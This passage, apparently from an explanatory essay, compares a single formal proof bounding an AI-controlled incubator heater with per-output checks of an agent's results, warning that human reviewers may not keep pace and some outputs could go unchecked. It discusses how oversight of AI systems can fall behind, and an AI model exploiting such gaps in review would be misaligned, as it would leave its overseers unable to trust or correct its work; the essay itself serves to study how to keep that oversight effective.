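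The second and third approaches also differ in when people have to do the work. The one-line limit on the incubator's heater needs one proof, which covers every output the network will ever produce. With output checks, each new output needs its own check, so checking has to keep up with the agent. The average result in OpenAI's release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, far less time than a mathematician may need to referee it. If agents get faster and reviewers don't, people will have to leave more outputs unused, accept some without checking them, or find more properties that a machine can check.
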